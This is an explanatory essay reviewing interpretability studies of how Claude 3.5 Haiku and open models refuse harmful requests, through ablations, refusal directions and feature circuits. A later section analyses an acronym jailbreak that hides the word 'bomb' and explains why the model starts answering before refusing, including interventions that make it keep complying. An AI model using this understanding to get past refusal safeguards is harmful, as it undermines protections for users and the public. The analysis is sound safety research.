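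It is also unclear how much Haiku infers. "Never mix bleach and ammonia" is a very common household warning, so Haiku may simply recognise the pair. The graph is consistent with Haiku not working out that the mixture produces a gas. The refusal depends on the combination either way, but if Haiku only recognises a familiar pair, the example is little evidence of how it handles dangerous combinations it has rarely seen.

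### Three ablations and the replies

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph with three constrained patching experiments on Haiku itself. They reversed the features with multipliers of −2 and −3, which are moderate for this kind of experiment. In another case study in the same paper, they raised a group of features to 20 times its activation and broke the model before they got the refusal they sought.

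After each change, they let Haiku write a reply at temperature 0, so it always picked the most probable next token. The percentages below are the other groups' activations relative to their original values, excluding those that stayed at exactly 100%.

| Features reversed | Other groups that changed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of bleach and ammonia | 0%, 0%, 35%, 55% | It complies with the request, but eventually adds a warning |
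| Harmful request | 48%, 53%, 88% | It doesn't refuse at first, and writes something closer to a public safety announcement than an advertisement |
| Human and Assistant | 2%, 16%, 84%, 99%, 122% | It immediately warns the user, in capitals, not to mix the two |

All three replies are coherent and on the subject, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The late warning after the danger ablation is also evidence against general damage. The researchers attribute this warning to the words "bleach" and "ammonia" in Haiku's own reply, where they had not ablated anything. If they are right, the ablation left Haiku's information about the danger intact and only blocked its use while Haiku processed the prompt.

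The safety announcement is the most informative of the three replies. Haiku wrote it when the harmful-request features were reversed, so Haiku no longer refused at once, but its reply still reflected the danger. It wrote the advertisement when the danger features were reversed. The two groups evidently carry different information, since reversing either one should have produced much the same reply if both carried the same refusal signal. Haiku can also use the information about danger for something other than a refusal.

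We would also expect this difference from a sequence of steps. Disabling an early step should remove everything that depends on it, here both the refusal and the warning, while disabling a later step should leave the earlier one available for other uses.

### What else could explain the replies

The same replies would also fit an arrangement in which the harmful-request features work alongside the danger features, rather than as a step between them and the refusal. If the danger features fed the refusal directly, and the refusal also needed the harmful-request features, reversing either group would prevent the refusal. Reversing the harmful-request features would still leave Haiku's representation of the danger intact.

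The activations give some support to the sequence from danger features to harmful-request features to refusal. When the researchers reversed the danger features, the harmful-request features fell to 55% of their original activation or lower. But the patch may have forced this fall, and the published diagram doesn't give the intervention layer, which would show whether it did. A better test would reverse the danger features while holding the harmful-request features at their recorded activations. If the danger features cause refusal through the harmful-request features, Haiku should refuse again, perhaps with a vague or wrong reason. If refusal also needs a direct signal from the danger features, Haiku should still write the advertisement.

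Other results suggest that the chain is incomplete. After the researchers reversed the harmful-request features, neither of the two later refusal groups fell below 48%. If those features were their only source of activation, both groups should have switched off, because a reversed input suppresses them. Part of their activation must come from elsewhere, such as the danger features, the dialogue features or error nodes. The fuzzy boundaries between groups could also explain the remaining activation, since some "refuse" features may sit in earlier layers than some "harmful request" features.

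The dialogue features may be an important part of the missing input. When Lindsey and colleagues reversed them, two groups of features fell to 2% and 16%. These groups very probably belong to the refusal chain, because the danger features shouldn't depend much on the dialogue format and on this account the warning features should rise. They describe the result as suppressing a "default refusal". When they asked Haiku about a person it did not know, they similarly found that features that respond to almost any Human/Assistant dialogue directly excited a group of "can't answer" features. But a default cannot explain the refusal to write the advertisement, because Haiku complied in the danger ablation even though the Human and Assistant features stayed at 100%. The refusal seems to need both the dialogue setting and the danger.

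The explanation of the immediate warning is weaker. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the Assistant and refusal features had been inhibiting the warning features, and the ablation removed that inhibition. The only value above 100% in the three experiments, 122%, probably belongs to the warning features, which would fit this explanation. However, a model that no longer treats its input as a conversation may continue it as ordinary text, and ordinary text that mentions bleach and ammonia together is very often a warning. Haiku could then have written the same warning even if no inhibition had been removed. Suppressing only the refusal features, and not the dialogue features, would be a better test. The harmful-request ablation comes close to this, and it did move the reply towards a warning.

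All of these results come from reversed features, which matters most for the danger ablation. A feature set to −2 times its activation writes the opposite of what it normally writes, and this may affect later layers in the same way as a sign that the mixture is safe. Haiku's compliance would then show that such a signal can override a refusal, but not that the refusal ordinarily depends on the danger features. Checking whether Haiku still refuses with those features set to zero would help to settle this.

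Replies at temperature 0 are also a coarse measure. If "I" had been only slightly more probable than another first word, a small intervention could have changed the whole reply, and a single completion cannot show how large the difference was. The researchers reported probabilities for another case in the paper, in which Haiku completes the year in a journal citation. The correct ending had a probability of 98.6% before they reversed a feature for addition, and afterwards a wrong ending was most likely, at 54.8%. The probability of "I" before and after each ablation would show how far the ablation weakened the refusal.

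### Which steps have been tested in Haiku

The changed output is the strongest evidence that the danger, harmful-request and dialogue features all affect whether Haiku refuses, at least when someone reverses them. The evidence from knock-on effects is harder to judge without knowing the intervention layer. The last refusal group probably lies late in the model, so when it weakens after the danger ablation, Haiku's own layers may well have passed the change on, possibly by a route that bypasses the harmful-request features.

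Two steps are supported only by the graph. The researchers do not report ablating the features for the individual words, so the link from "bleach" and "ammonia" to the danger features is untested in Haiku itself. They also did not separately perturb the "assistant should refuse" group to see whether it drives the group that promotes "I". The simplified diagram leaves out error nodes, and the researchers do not report how much of the influence on "I" came through them.

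The first step was not tested, but Haiku's behaviour on the simpler prompts partly makes up for this. Haiku writes the advertisement for either product alone, as expected if the refusal depends on features for the danger of mixing. But the researchers present this as the reason the case is interesting, not as a prediction from the graph, and any account in which the combination matters would fit it equally well. The graph does allow more specific predictions. Since the danger features also respond to vinegar, the same mechanism should make Haiku refuse to advertise cleaning with bleach and vinegar, and Haiku should write advertisements for pairs of products that do not activate these features.

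Presenting the same request without chat formatting would test the role of the dialogue features. *BioRefusalAudit* tested the effect of formatting on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model, which refused 65 of 75 prompts with its usual chat formatting and none without it. This result agrees with the Human/Assistant ablation in Haiku, although removing the formatting changes much more than one group of features. For Haiku, what the model writes instead of refusing would be more informative than whether it refuses. If Haiku warned readers about the mixture whenever the same request appeared as plain text, the format alone would be enough to explain the warning, without lifted inhibition.

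## Features shared by many refusals, and evidence from other methods

In the graph for the bleach-and-ammonia request, features for one specific danger excite harmful-request features, which also respond to many other kinds of request. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that this pattern is common in Haiku, with features for particular harms, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, exciting a shared group of harmful-request features that triggers the refusal. A graph of one prompt can't show whether the pattern is common, so they also examined how the features connect across prompts and drew graphs for many more harmful requests.

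### Global weights and interference

Part of one feature's influence on another is the same on every prompt. When a later feature at the same token position directly reads what an earlier one writes to the residual stream, the effect has a fixed strength per unit of source activation. Ameisen and colleagues call this strength a virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ it is

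$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle$$

with $d_s^{\,\ell}$ and $e_t$ as in the edge weights of an attribution graph. Virtual weights are a simple form of global weights, which are connection strengths that hold across prompts.

Virtual weights are hard to use on their own because of interference. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and nearly every pair has some virtual weight. Many large weights connect features that are never active together, so they never affect what the model does. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

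Their remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the source and target activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation there.

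Suppose a harmful-request feature has an activation of 5 on 100 tokens of the sample. A feature for hacking backdoors has a virtual weight of 0.2 to it, and a feature for soup recipes has a virtual weight of 0.8. The backdoor feature has an activation of 4 on 50 of those tokens, while the recipe feature has the same activation on only one. The fractions are 2 and 0.04, so TWERA is 0.4 for the backdoor feature and 0.032 for the recipe feature. The recipe feature's TWERA is less than a tenth of the backdoor feature's, even though its virtual weight is four times as large. In the games example, this reweighting removed many unrelated features and kept sensible ones, including a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

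The correction can also go too far. Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together. This is a particular problem for refusal because features for specific harms and features for harmful requests will often be active on the same text whether or not one excites the other, so a tiny positive weight between them is enough for a high TWERA.

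TWERA also handles inhibition poorly, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge. If a feature for fiction turned off the harmful-request feature whenever it was active, the product $a_t a_s$ would always be zero, and so would TWERA, however negative the virtual weight. The more completely one feature suppresses another, the less of the connection TWERA captures, so a map of refusal drawn with these weights shows what promotes refusal but can miss what prevents it. The map also leaves out anything that attention carries between positions, such as the step that combines "bleach" with "ammonia".

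Both vectors in a virtual weight come from the transcoder. Haiku contributes only the activations researchers use to calculate the averages. A strong global weight therefore describes the replacement model, and Haiku's neurons may connect the same two concepts differently or not at all. Global weights also contain no error terms, so a list of the strongest inputs to a harmful-request feature doesn't show how much of its activation those inputs explain.

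### The same features on 200 harmful prompts

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed the TWERA weights backward to features for specific harms or categories of harm. These features also activated outside Human/Assistant dialogue. Following the weights forward from the general feature led to refusal features in deeper layers.

As a check, they drew attribution graphs for 200 varied prompts from Sorry-Bench, a public dataset of harmful requests, and ranked features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential on the prompts that Haiku refused. These features were also strongly connected to each other in the global weights.

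The recurrence makes it much less likely that the harmful-request features in the cleaning-products case were specific to that prompt. The agreement between the graphs and the global weights is weaker support than it seems, because both depend on the same transcoder, and features often active together on harmful requests will tend to score highly in both. Some of the recurring features may also matter for any reply that begins with "I". Ranking features on harmless prompts with similar openings would help identify them. Lindsey and colleagues do not report perturbing the recurring features across the 200 prompts, so for most of these refusals the evidence is a path in the graph, with no reported test in Haiku.

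They also compared the vectors that the recurring features write, which fell only weakly into several groups by meaning. They conclude that refusal is probably more complicated than one linear test that separates harmful from harmless requests. They leave open whether the mechanism resembles a funnel, in which many detectors of specific harms feed a few general harm features, which then trigger one or more standard refusals. They also don't know how narrow such a funnel would be. It could range from a single yes-or-no signal for all requests to different general features for a politically charged request and a request for a weapon.

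### Directions and cones

Researchers have studied the width of this bottleneck in open models without using a replacement model. Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones to get a single vector, the refusal direction. Suppressing this direction in the model's own activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The intervention doesn't use features, so the result doesn't depend on how well a transcoder fits the model or how large its error terms are.

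This finding is consistent with many refusals sharing a general signal. However, Lindsey and colleagues think the direction may represent harm in general more than the assistant's refusal. The safety announcement that Haiku wrote in the cleaning-products case suggests a similar distinction. Another possible explanation Lindsey and colleagues give for the difference from earlier work is that Haiku has had stronger safety training, so researchers have to intervene further upstream to prevent a refusal.

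Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that one direction is too simple a description. They describe a cone of refusal directions. Mathematically, a cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with weights that are zero or positive:

$$C = \Big\{ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k v_k \;:\; \lambda_k \ge 0 \Big\}$$

With $K = 1$ the cone is a single direction, and with larger $K$ it contains many directions that can each influence refusal. Lindsey and colleagues regard their weak clusters as consistent with a cone. The agreement is loose, because a cone contains directions that influence refusal when a researcher intervenes along them, while the clusters are groups of vectors that Haiku's transcoder features write. A model could have many effective directions but use only one in ordinary refusals.

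Different directions may also have much the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines several kinds of refusal and non-compliance and finds that their directions differ geometrically. Yet steering with any of them, by adding increasing amounts of that vector, made the model refuse more often, including on harmless prompts, as if they all adjusted a single control. Weak clusters in Haiku are therefore poor evidence for separate mechanisms, since features that write different vectors may still lead to the same decision. These results would fit a process in which many different intermediate features feed into a narrower final stage.

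### Whether finetuning connected existing concepts of harm

Lindsey and colleagues also propose how this structure arises. During pretraining, the model learns many separate concepts of harm from ordinary text. Finetuning then connects these concepts to more general harmful-request features, which trigger refusals.

They support this with three observations. First, the features for specific harms are mostly active on text resembling pretraining data, while the general ones are mostly active when a user in a dialogue asks for something harmful or inappropriate. Second, the specific features excite the general ones in the global weights. Third, dictionaries (the sets of features that a transcoder or sparse autoencoder learns) contained very few refusal features when Anthropic trained them only on pretraining data.

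The dictionary result has a simpler explanation. Dictionary training favors features that reduce reconstruction error on the training text, and a refusal feature reduces it little if refusals are rare in that text. The dictionary could therefore lack a refusal feature even if Haiku represents refusal clearly.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this explanation. Kissane and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using general web text and the other using chat transcripts, and tested how well each could rebuild the model's refusal direction. Both had the same number of features and the same amount of training data. The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to rebuild the direction better than a single feature from the chat autoencoder did. Kissane and colleagues interpret that chat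 feature as marking the end of a harmful request. The web-text feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm more generally.

They then separated the effect of the data from the effect of the model. A dictionary trained on chat data with the base model (the version before chat finetuning) reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on web text with the chat model, so the training data mattered more than whether the model had been finetuned. This was an interim report on one very small model, with one dictionary per condition, but it shows that a dictionary trained only on pretraining data can lack refusal features for reasons unrelated to what finetuning changed. The same comparison for Haiku would require dictionaries trained on its activations from before and after finetuning, using the same chat data.

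Other results support the idea that finetuning reuses existing concepts. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Gemma-2-2B with ordinary text and applied it to both the base model and the chat model. For each model, they selected the 64 features whose activity increased most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were in both lists. Suppressing a weighted combination of features from the chat model's list affected refusal about as strongly as suppressing the refusal direction itself, and adding the combination to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time. A combination from the base model's list had much weaker effects. So features learned before finetuning can take part in refusal afterward, once they become active on different prompts.

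Galichin and colleagues conclude that finetuning recombines old features and doesn't need to create new ones. This agrees with the first half of Anthropic's hypothesis but makes the second half harder to establish. Their dictionary, trained without chat data, contained enough features to influence refusal. However, it took dozens of them, and the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the refusal direction, where 1 would mean the same direction. One general harmful-request feature in Anthropic's dictionary might therefore appear as a combination of many features in another. If so, the absence of a refusal feature from a pretraining-only dictionary would be weak evidence that finetuning had created a new concept.

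Refusal may not begin with finetuning. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) treats base models as not refusing, and identifies a part of the weight change between base and finetuned models that is responsible for refusal but not for general capabilities. Galichin and colleagues, who studied Gemma-2-2B, also describe refusal as absent from base models. But Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, report that the base version of Gemma-2-2B refused 22.9% of the prompts in a large dataset. The disagreement may come from different prompts or from how an AI judge classified the often repetitive output of base models. If base models do refuse some requests, pretraining has already given them a weak link between harm and refusal, and finetuning may mainly strengthen it.

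These studies make it likely that refusal uses concepts of harm learned in pretraining and that finetuning changes when those concepts lead to a refusal. They give much less support to the claim that finetuning creates the general harmful-request features.

### Features behind refusal in open models

Sparse autoencoders offer a check independent of Anthropic's transcoders. Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, applied them to Gemma-2-2B-IT and LLaMA-3.1-8B-IT, two open models trained to follow instructions. The researchers looked for sets of features that the models' refusals of harmful prompts depended on. They started with features close to a refusal direction, reduced these to a small set, and then looked for other features that interacted with that set. This produced a broad collection of features.

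As in Haiku, many of these features concern harm, but the study's 2025 preprint also lists features for uncertainty, programming and punctuation. The punctuation features might mark where a request ends and the reply begins, or their labels might be wrong. Either way, a feature can be important to refusal without representing harm, and a diagram that groups the important features under "harmful request" and "refusal" may hide this.

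Prakash and colleagues also found redundant features that stay dormant until researchers suppress earlier ones. If Haiku has such features, they could compensate for a perturbation and preserve the refusal.

Swain and Dutta studied inactive features more directly, using a separate transcoder for each layer of five open models. A safety feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features keep it below its threshold. To test the second possibility, they amplified the features with negative connections to a safety feature while leaving the prompt unchanged. The safety feature became less active and the models refused less often, while amplifying random features from the same layers had little effect. This is evidence for the inhibitory connections that TWERA tends to miss. Restoring a single suppressed feature rarely brought the refusal back, so refusal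 in these models probably depends on several features together.

One of Swain and Dutta's results is hard to reconcile with a narrow funnel. If many specific harms passed through one general feature, disabling that feature should affect refusal more than disabling a specialised one. Among ten features they interpreted in Gemma-2-2B, the broadest, which responded to nearly every category of harm, had the smallest effect. Disabling it ended 49% of the refusals on which they tested it, compared with more than 80% for each of two specialised features. (The paper gives the highest value for this model as 81% in one place and 85% in another.) However, they tested each feature only on prompts where it was active, so the percentages refer to different requests. They suggest that several broad features overlap, so the others can compensate for the loss of one. A group of several dozen general features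 in Haiku could behave the same way.

Other studies suggest where in a conversation the signal forms. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) compares harmful prompts with nearly identical harmless ones in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Copying internal activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one made refusal more likely, most clearly at the harmful word and the object after it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracks seven refusal-linked transcoder features in Gemma-2-it on one harmful prompt. The features were almost inactive during a harmful continuation and became active on the tokens that open an assistant's turn. Both results would fit a model that first detects harm at particular words, then activates refusal features when it is about to reply. But they come from different models, and the Gemma result is only a correlation on one prompt.

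*CRaFT* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to Anthropic's method. It uses a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-3-1B-it and reports that features with more influence in its attribution graphs affect refusal more than features chosen for their activation.

### Why shared features do not confirm shared connections

Most of this evidence concerns which features or directions matter, which is easier to establish than how they connect. A direction at one layer contains the sum of what all earlier layers have written to it. Suppose a model has separate detectors for hacking, poisons and forged documents, and each writes a little of the refusal direction without activating a general harmful-request feature. Harmful prompts would still differ from harmless ones along that direction, and changing it would still change refusal. This experiment therefore does not test whether a general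 harmful-request feature sits between the detectors and the refusal, as it does in Anthropic's account.

The studies are also less independent than they appear. Prakash et al. began their search near a refusal direction, so some agreement between their features and that direction is due to the study's design. Kissane et al. and Galichin et al. likewise judged their features by how well the features could reconstruct a refusal direction.

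Tracing the direction back to its causes comes closer to testing the connections. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* examines how Gemma-2-2b-it generates the refusal direction from a given prompt. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models* (2025) describes similar work by Lee and colleagues, who identified sparse-autoencoder features that causally activate the direction later in the model. This is evidence of a path from earlier features to a general signal, but it does not show that the signal consists of the same harmful-request features as in Haiku.

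In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined the connections before and after a refusal direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the model's own components without a transcoder. They measured how strongly the direction was present at layer 15 and searched for the earlier connections that produce this value. After they removed the value, a connected set of 699 of the roughly 261,000 candidate connections recovered nearly 99% of it.

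They then disabled a larger set of 3,000 high-ranking connections. The log-odds of refusal, where positive values favour refusing, fell from 4.9 to −9.7. Disabling random sets of comparable connections left the log-odds between 4.5 and 4.7. Restoring only the amount of the refusal direction at each token of the prompt raised them to 4.1, recovering 94% of the drop. In this model, nearly all of the effect of those connections on the start of the reply passed through one number per token, the amount of the refusal direction.

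This is good evidence for a narrow bottleneck, though the method favours that result. The researchers selected connections by how well they rebuilt the refusal direction, so connections that promote refusal in another way would have ranked low. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu say that the experiment does not show that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

They also traced the later connections that carry the effect of steering to the model's output, but they warn that the model may not use these connections when nobody intervenes. For example, steering along a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, clearly changed the replies, but exchanging only that direction's component between prompts that asked for sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers accounted for less than a third of the difference in behaviour. The refusal direction accounted for much more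 of the effect they tested. But the connections they traced run between attention and MLP components that have no labels, so they do not show whether the signal came from a concept such as hacking or toxic gas.

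## A jailbreak that hides the dangerous word, and the part played by attention

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a harmful request that Haiku refuses only partway through its answer. The user asks how to make a bomb without writing the word "bomb". Instead, the user gives an innocuous phrase and asks the model to join the first letters of its words and explain how to make the result. Haiku writes the word in capitals, starts to explain in one sentence, then begins the next with "However" and declines to continue.

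When the user writes the word out, Haiku refuses the same request immediately, so researchers can compare two prompts with the same harmful meaning and look for the step missing from the jailbreak. Lindsey and colleagues asked why Haiku doesn't refuse at once, why it continues after writing the word, and why it refuses at the next sentence. They expect other jailbreaks to work through other mechanisms, so their answers are about this one prompt.

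### The direct request

Haiku's reply to the direct request begins with "I", and the graph traced back from that word contains this path:

"bomb" → bombs and weapons → making a bomb → requests about dangerous weapons → harmful requests and refusals → "I"

The word "make" joins the path at the "making a bomb" features. These features respond to something narrower than the subject of bombs, which is common in ordinary text. Features for Human/Assistant dialogue and for requests join the path just before the group for harmful requests and refusals. As with bleach and ammonia, the graph shows that information from two words comes together but not why attention connects them.

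Lindsey and colleagues do not report perturbing any part of this graph, so the path by itself is evidence only about the local replacement model. They use the graph mainly as a baseline, and give the activations of several features in the jailbreak as percentages of their values here.

### Why Haiku writes the word

Haiku begins its reply to the jailbreak with the hidden word, but the graph for that first token suggests that it did not decode the message beforehand. Features for each word of the phrase combine with features for extracting initials, and each combination excites a feature that promotes one letter in one position. These letter features never feed a feature for the whole word or for bombs. Each separately raises the score of the output, and the correct word is chosen because their contributions add up. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has no internal representation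 of the word's meaning before writing it, and so nothing that could trigger a refusal at this stage.

Haiku's spelling errors support this account. It almost always gets the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it goes wrong after that. A model that represented the concept of a bomb before writing the word should rarely misspell it. Consistent with these errors, the graph contains a group of features for the letter B that, unexpectedly, does not contribute positively to the correct output.

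In the 18-layer model's graph for the acronym prompt, by contrast, letters did combine. Ameisen and colleagues found a "say DA_" group, which weakened when they suppressed the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics". The method can therefore detect letters combining, at least in that model and with that transcoder. But a "say DAG" feature only promotes a string of letters, so finding a similar feature in the jailbreak graph would not have shown that Haiku represented what the word refers to.

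It is harder to establish from a graph that a concept is absent than that it is present. A feature for bombs could have been active in Haiku's transcoder without affecting the next word, and pruning would then have removed it from the graph. The error nodes could also contain the concept. Lindsey and colleagues partly dealt with the first possibility by looking at feature activations directly, and they did find faint signs of harm in the prompt:

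- A feature that responds mainly to making weapons was active where the user asks for instructions, but it also responds more weakly to making other things.
- Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active around the start of the assistant's turn, at about 2% of their activation in the direct request.
- A less specific feature, often related to refusal, reached 30% of its baseline activation there.

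In ordinary refusals, harmful-request features often fire on the line breaks between the user's request and the assistant's reply, so an activation of 2% there is unusually low. The harmful meaning was therefore probably too weakly represented to affect the first word of the reply. The activations don't fully support the stronger claim that Haiku does not understand the message at all.

### Why it does not refuse after writing the word

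Once Haiku has written the word, it no longer has to assemble it, because the word is now part of the input for predicting the next token. Yet Haiku still begins an explanation.

The graphs for these next few tokens attribute them mostly to simple copying, grammar and induction, in which a model repeats a continuation that followed the same words earlier. They contain no strong path toward a refusal. This is limited evidence, because graphs with frozen attention explain copying least well. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that Haiku attended to that name because it came after "Aunt". In the jailbreak, the graphs can likewise show which words Haiku copied, but not why it attended to them rather than to something that would have led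 to a refusal.

A more basic limitation is also that a graph contains only active features, while Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why refusal features did not become active. They therefore searched the activations on the written word for features that might be related to harmful requests or refusals, and found two plausible candidates. One reached about 30% of its maximum activation on the direct request and the other about 10%.

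Ameisen and colleagues propose two ways to find inactive features that matter. Researchers can compare pairs of prompts and focus on features active in at least one of them, or they can remove active features and see which inactive ones turn on. Which method works here depends on why the refusal features are inactive in the jailbreak. If another feature suppresses them, removing that feature should turn them on. If they simply lack an input, removing features won't turn them on, and only a comparison with another prompt can show what is missing.

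Comparing the jailbreak with the direct request led Lindsey and colleagues to the second explanation. At the word "bomb" in Haiku's reply, features for bombs were active, and features for requesting instructions were active elsewhere in the text, but the "making a bomb" features that combine the two were not. Those features became active a few words later, when Haiku restated the request. The researchers therefore suggest that Haiku's attention heads, the units of an attention layer that move information between positions, had failed to combine the two ideas, so Haiku did not yet represent that the user wanted instructions for making a bomb.

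### Adding the missing feature

To test this, they activated one "make a bomb" feature on the word itself, at 10 times the activation it reaches later in Haiku's reply. Harmful-request features became active, and the intervention could make Haiku refuse immediately. They then tried other early-layer features, which respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. At the strengths they tried, the probability of refusal rose from almost nothing to at most 6%, and refusal was never the most likely output, although Haiku sometimes refused before the next sentence.

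The difference is good evidence that the effect depends on the narrower concept. Strong activation at that position was not enough by itself, since the general features had little effect across a range of strengths. Using other early-layer features also makes it less likely that the result depended on how deep in the model the researchers intervened.

A multiplier of 10 is far from normal operation, however, and the features can be active at nearly full natural strength without producing an immediate refusal. By the time Haiku has restated the request, both of the "making a bomb" features from the direct request are active at roughly 80% of their baseline values. Haiku still doesn't refuse, and the probability that its next word is "I", followed by a refusal, is only about 5%. The features' absence from the written word could still explain the missed refusal, because Haiku might refuse more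 readily at that word than in the middle of a sentence. Activating the feature at its ordinary strength on the word would be a more direct test.

The intervention also produced a refusal only when attention patterns were free to change. With attention frozen at its original values, the same feature at the same strength did not make Haiku refuse. This fits the idea that something goes wrong in attention. But if the only problem had been that attention failed to deliver the combined concept, inserting the concept by hand should have caused a refusal even with attention frozen. Some later step evidently also depends on where Haiku attends. For example, the new feature might cause the model to attend back to the user's request or to the features that mark the assistant's role.

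The location of that later step is unclear, because the researchers do not report whether the harmful-request features also needed unfrozen attention to become active, or only the refusal did. They also do not specify how they set attention for the general "bomb" features. If they froze it, the comparison with the specific feature would be unfair, because freezing attention blocked that feature's effect too.

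### From the first words to the end of the sentence

After Haiku has restated the request, two tendencies compete. One is to refuse a request that it now represents as harmful, and the other is to finish the sentence it has begun. Lindsey and colleagues followed the competition through the probabilities of Haiku's next words:

- After the opening phrase of the explanation, it starts a refusal with a probability of about 5%.
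- Just before it would name a first ingredient, about 30% of completions still avoid a real answer, for instance by switching to a vague expression and declining to be specific.
- Once it has named one, it very probably continues the list until the end of the clause or sentence. The researchers checked this by examining every plausible alternative word at each position by hand.

These are observations of Haiku running normally, so they don't depend on the transcoder. They show that Haiku's chances of switching to a refusal change sharply from one word to the next and that it rarely switches in the middle of a grammatical unit, but not what causes this pattern inside the model.

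The outcome also depends on the exact wording of the phrase. When the researchers replaced one word, Haiku refused with high probability right after the opening words of its explanation. Because the mechanism depends so much on an irrelevant word, it is hard to describe in general terms, and the account of this jailbreak may not hold even for close variants.

### The test of the "new sentence" features

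The graph for "However" suggests why Haiku refuses in the next sentence. Harmful-request features and "new sentence" features together promote the word. The first group receives input from the "making a bomb" features on Haiku's own restatement of the request, and the second is active on full stops and similar tokens. So the harmful-request features may already favour a refusal during the first sentence, and the start of a new sentence may then allow Haiku to change course.

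The graph also contains another group of refusal features, which suppress "However" and promote "I", the start of a second form of refusal. The graph therefore suggests that the "new sentence" features should affect how Haiku refuses more than whether it refuses. Without them, "However" would be less strongly promoted, and "I" should replace it.

Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero. With attention frozen, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly, as expected from the graph. With attention free to change, the same intervention made Haiku keep complying with the request.

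This is the case's most important result for judging what attribution graphs show about the original model. The researchers changed the same features by the same amount on the same prompt, but the conclusion about refusal reversed when attention was no longer frozen. With frozen attention, Haiku appeared to refuse with or without the "new sentence" features, whereas with free attention the refusal depended on them. The multiplier of zero makes the result more convincing because it only removes the features. General damage is an unlikely explanation because Haiku continued its answer.

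The run with free attention is the better guide to whether Haiku would refuse, since nothing holds its attention fixed in ordinary use. The run with frozen attention tests only whether the connections in the graph work as drawn when attention stays as it was, and they mostly did. The graph's prediction, which assumes fixed attention, was correct for the frozen run but wrong for the free one.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the key mechanism depends on how the model computes attention patterns and does not appear in their graphs. They also changed the prompt in a way their hypothesis predicted would delay the refusal, and the jailbreak became somewhat more effective.

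### Why the graph misses the reversal

The reason lies in how an attention head works. Let $x_q$ be the residual stream at the position that receives information, called the query position, and $x_k$ the residual stream at an earlier or equal position, called the key position. Leaving aside a constant scaling factor, the head calculates a score for each key position, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses these shares to mix what it reads:

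$$s_{qk} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k \qquad \alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{qj}}} \qquad o_q = \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it carries from there. The shares $\alpha_{qk}$ are the attention pattern. If a perturbation changes the residual stream a little, the head's output changes by approximately

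$$\Delta o_q \approx \sum_k \alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, \Delta x_k \;+\; \sum_k \Delta\alpha_{qk}\, W_{OV}\, x_k$$

The first sum is the change in what the head carries, which an attribution graph includes. The second sum is the change in where the head attends. Freezing attention sets this second sum to zero in both the graph and a perturbation experiment, so the two can agree perfectly while both omit the effect that determines what the model does.

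An invented example with one attention head shows how this could produce the reversal. Suppose that, when Haiku reaches the end of its first sentence, the head reads from both the phrase in which Haiku restated the request and the rest of the sentence. Attending only to the phrase would add 5 units to a refusal feature with a threshold of 3.5, and attending only to the rest would add nothing. The "new sentence" feature raises the head's score for the phrase from 0 to 2, while the score for the rest stays at 0.

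| Condition | Attention to the phrase | Input to the refusal feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 88% | 4.4 | Active |
| "New sentence" at zero, attention frozen | 88% | 4.4 | Active |
| "New sentence" at zero, attention free | 50% | 2.5 | Inactive |

The graph for the normal run would contain an edge of 4.4 from the phrase to the refusal feature and none from "new sentence". Every edge would be correct under frozen attention. But a reader would conclude that the end of the sentence has nothing to do with the refusal, although the refusal feature would have stayed off without it.

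Whether Haiku works like this is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues do not identify the attention heads involved, where these heads attend, or how removing the "new sentence" features changes where they attend. Removing the features might instead make the end of the sentence look like the middle of one, so that Haiku attends to its unfinished list and continues it. The features would then affect whether Haiku continues the list, and refusal would merely be an alternative that becomes possible when the list ends.

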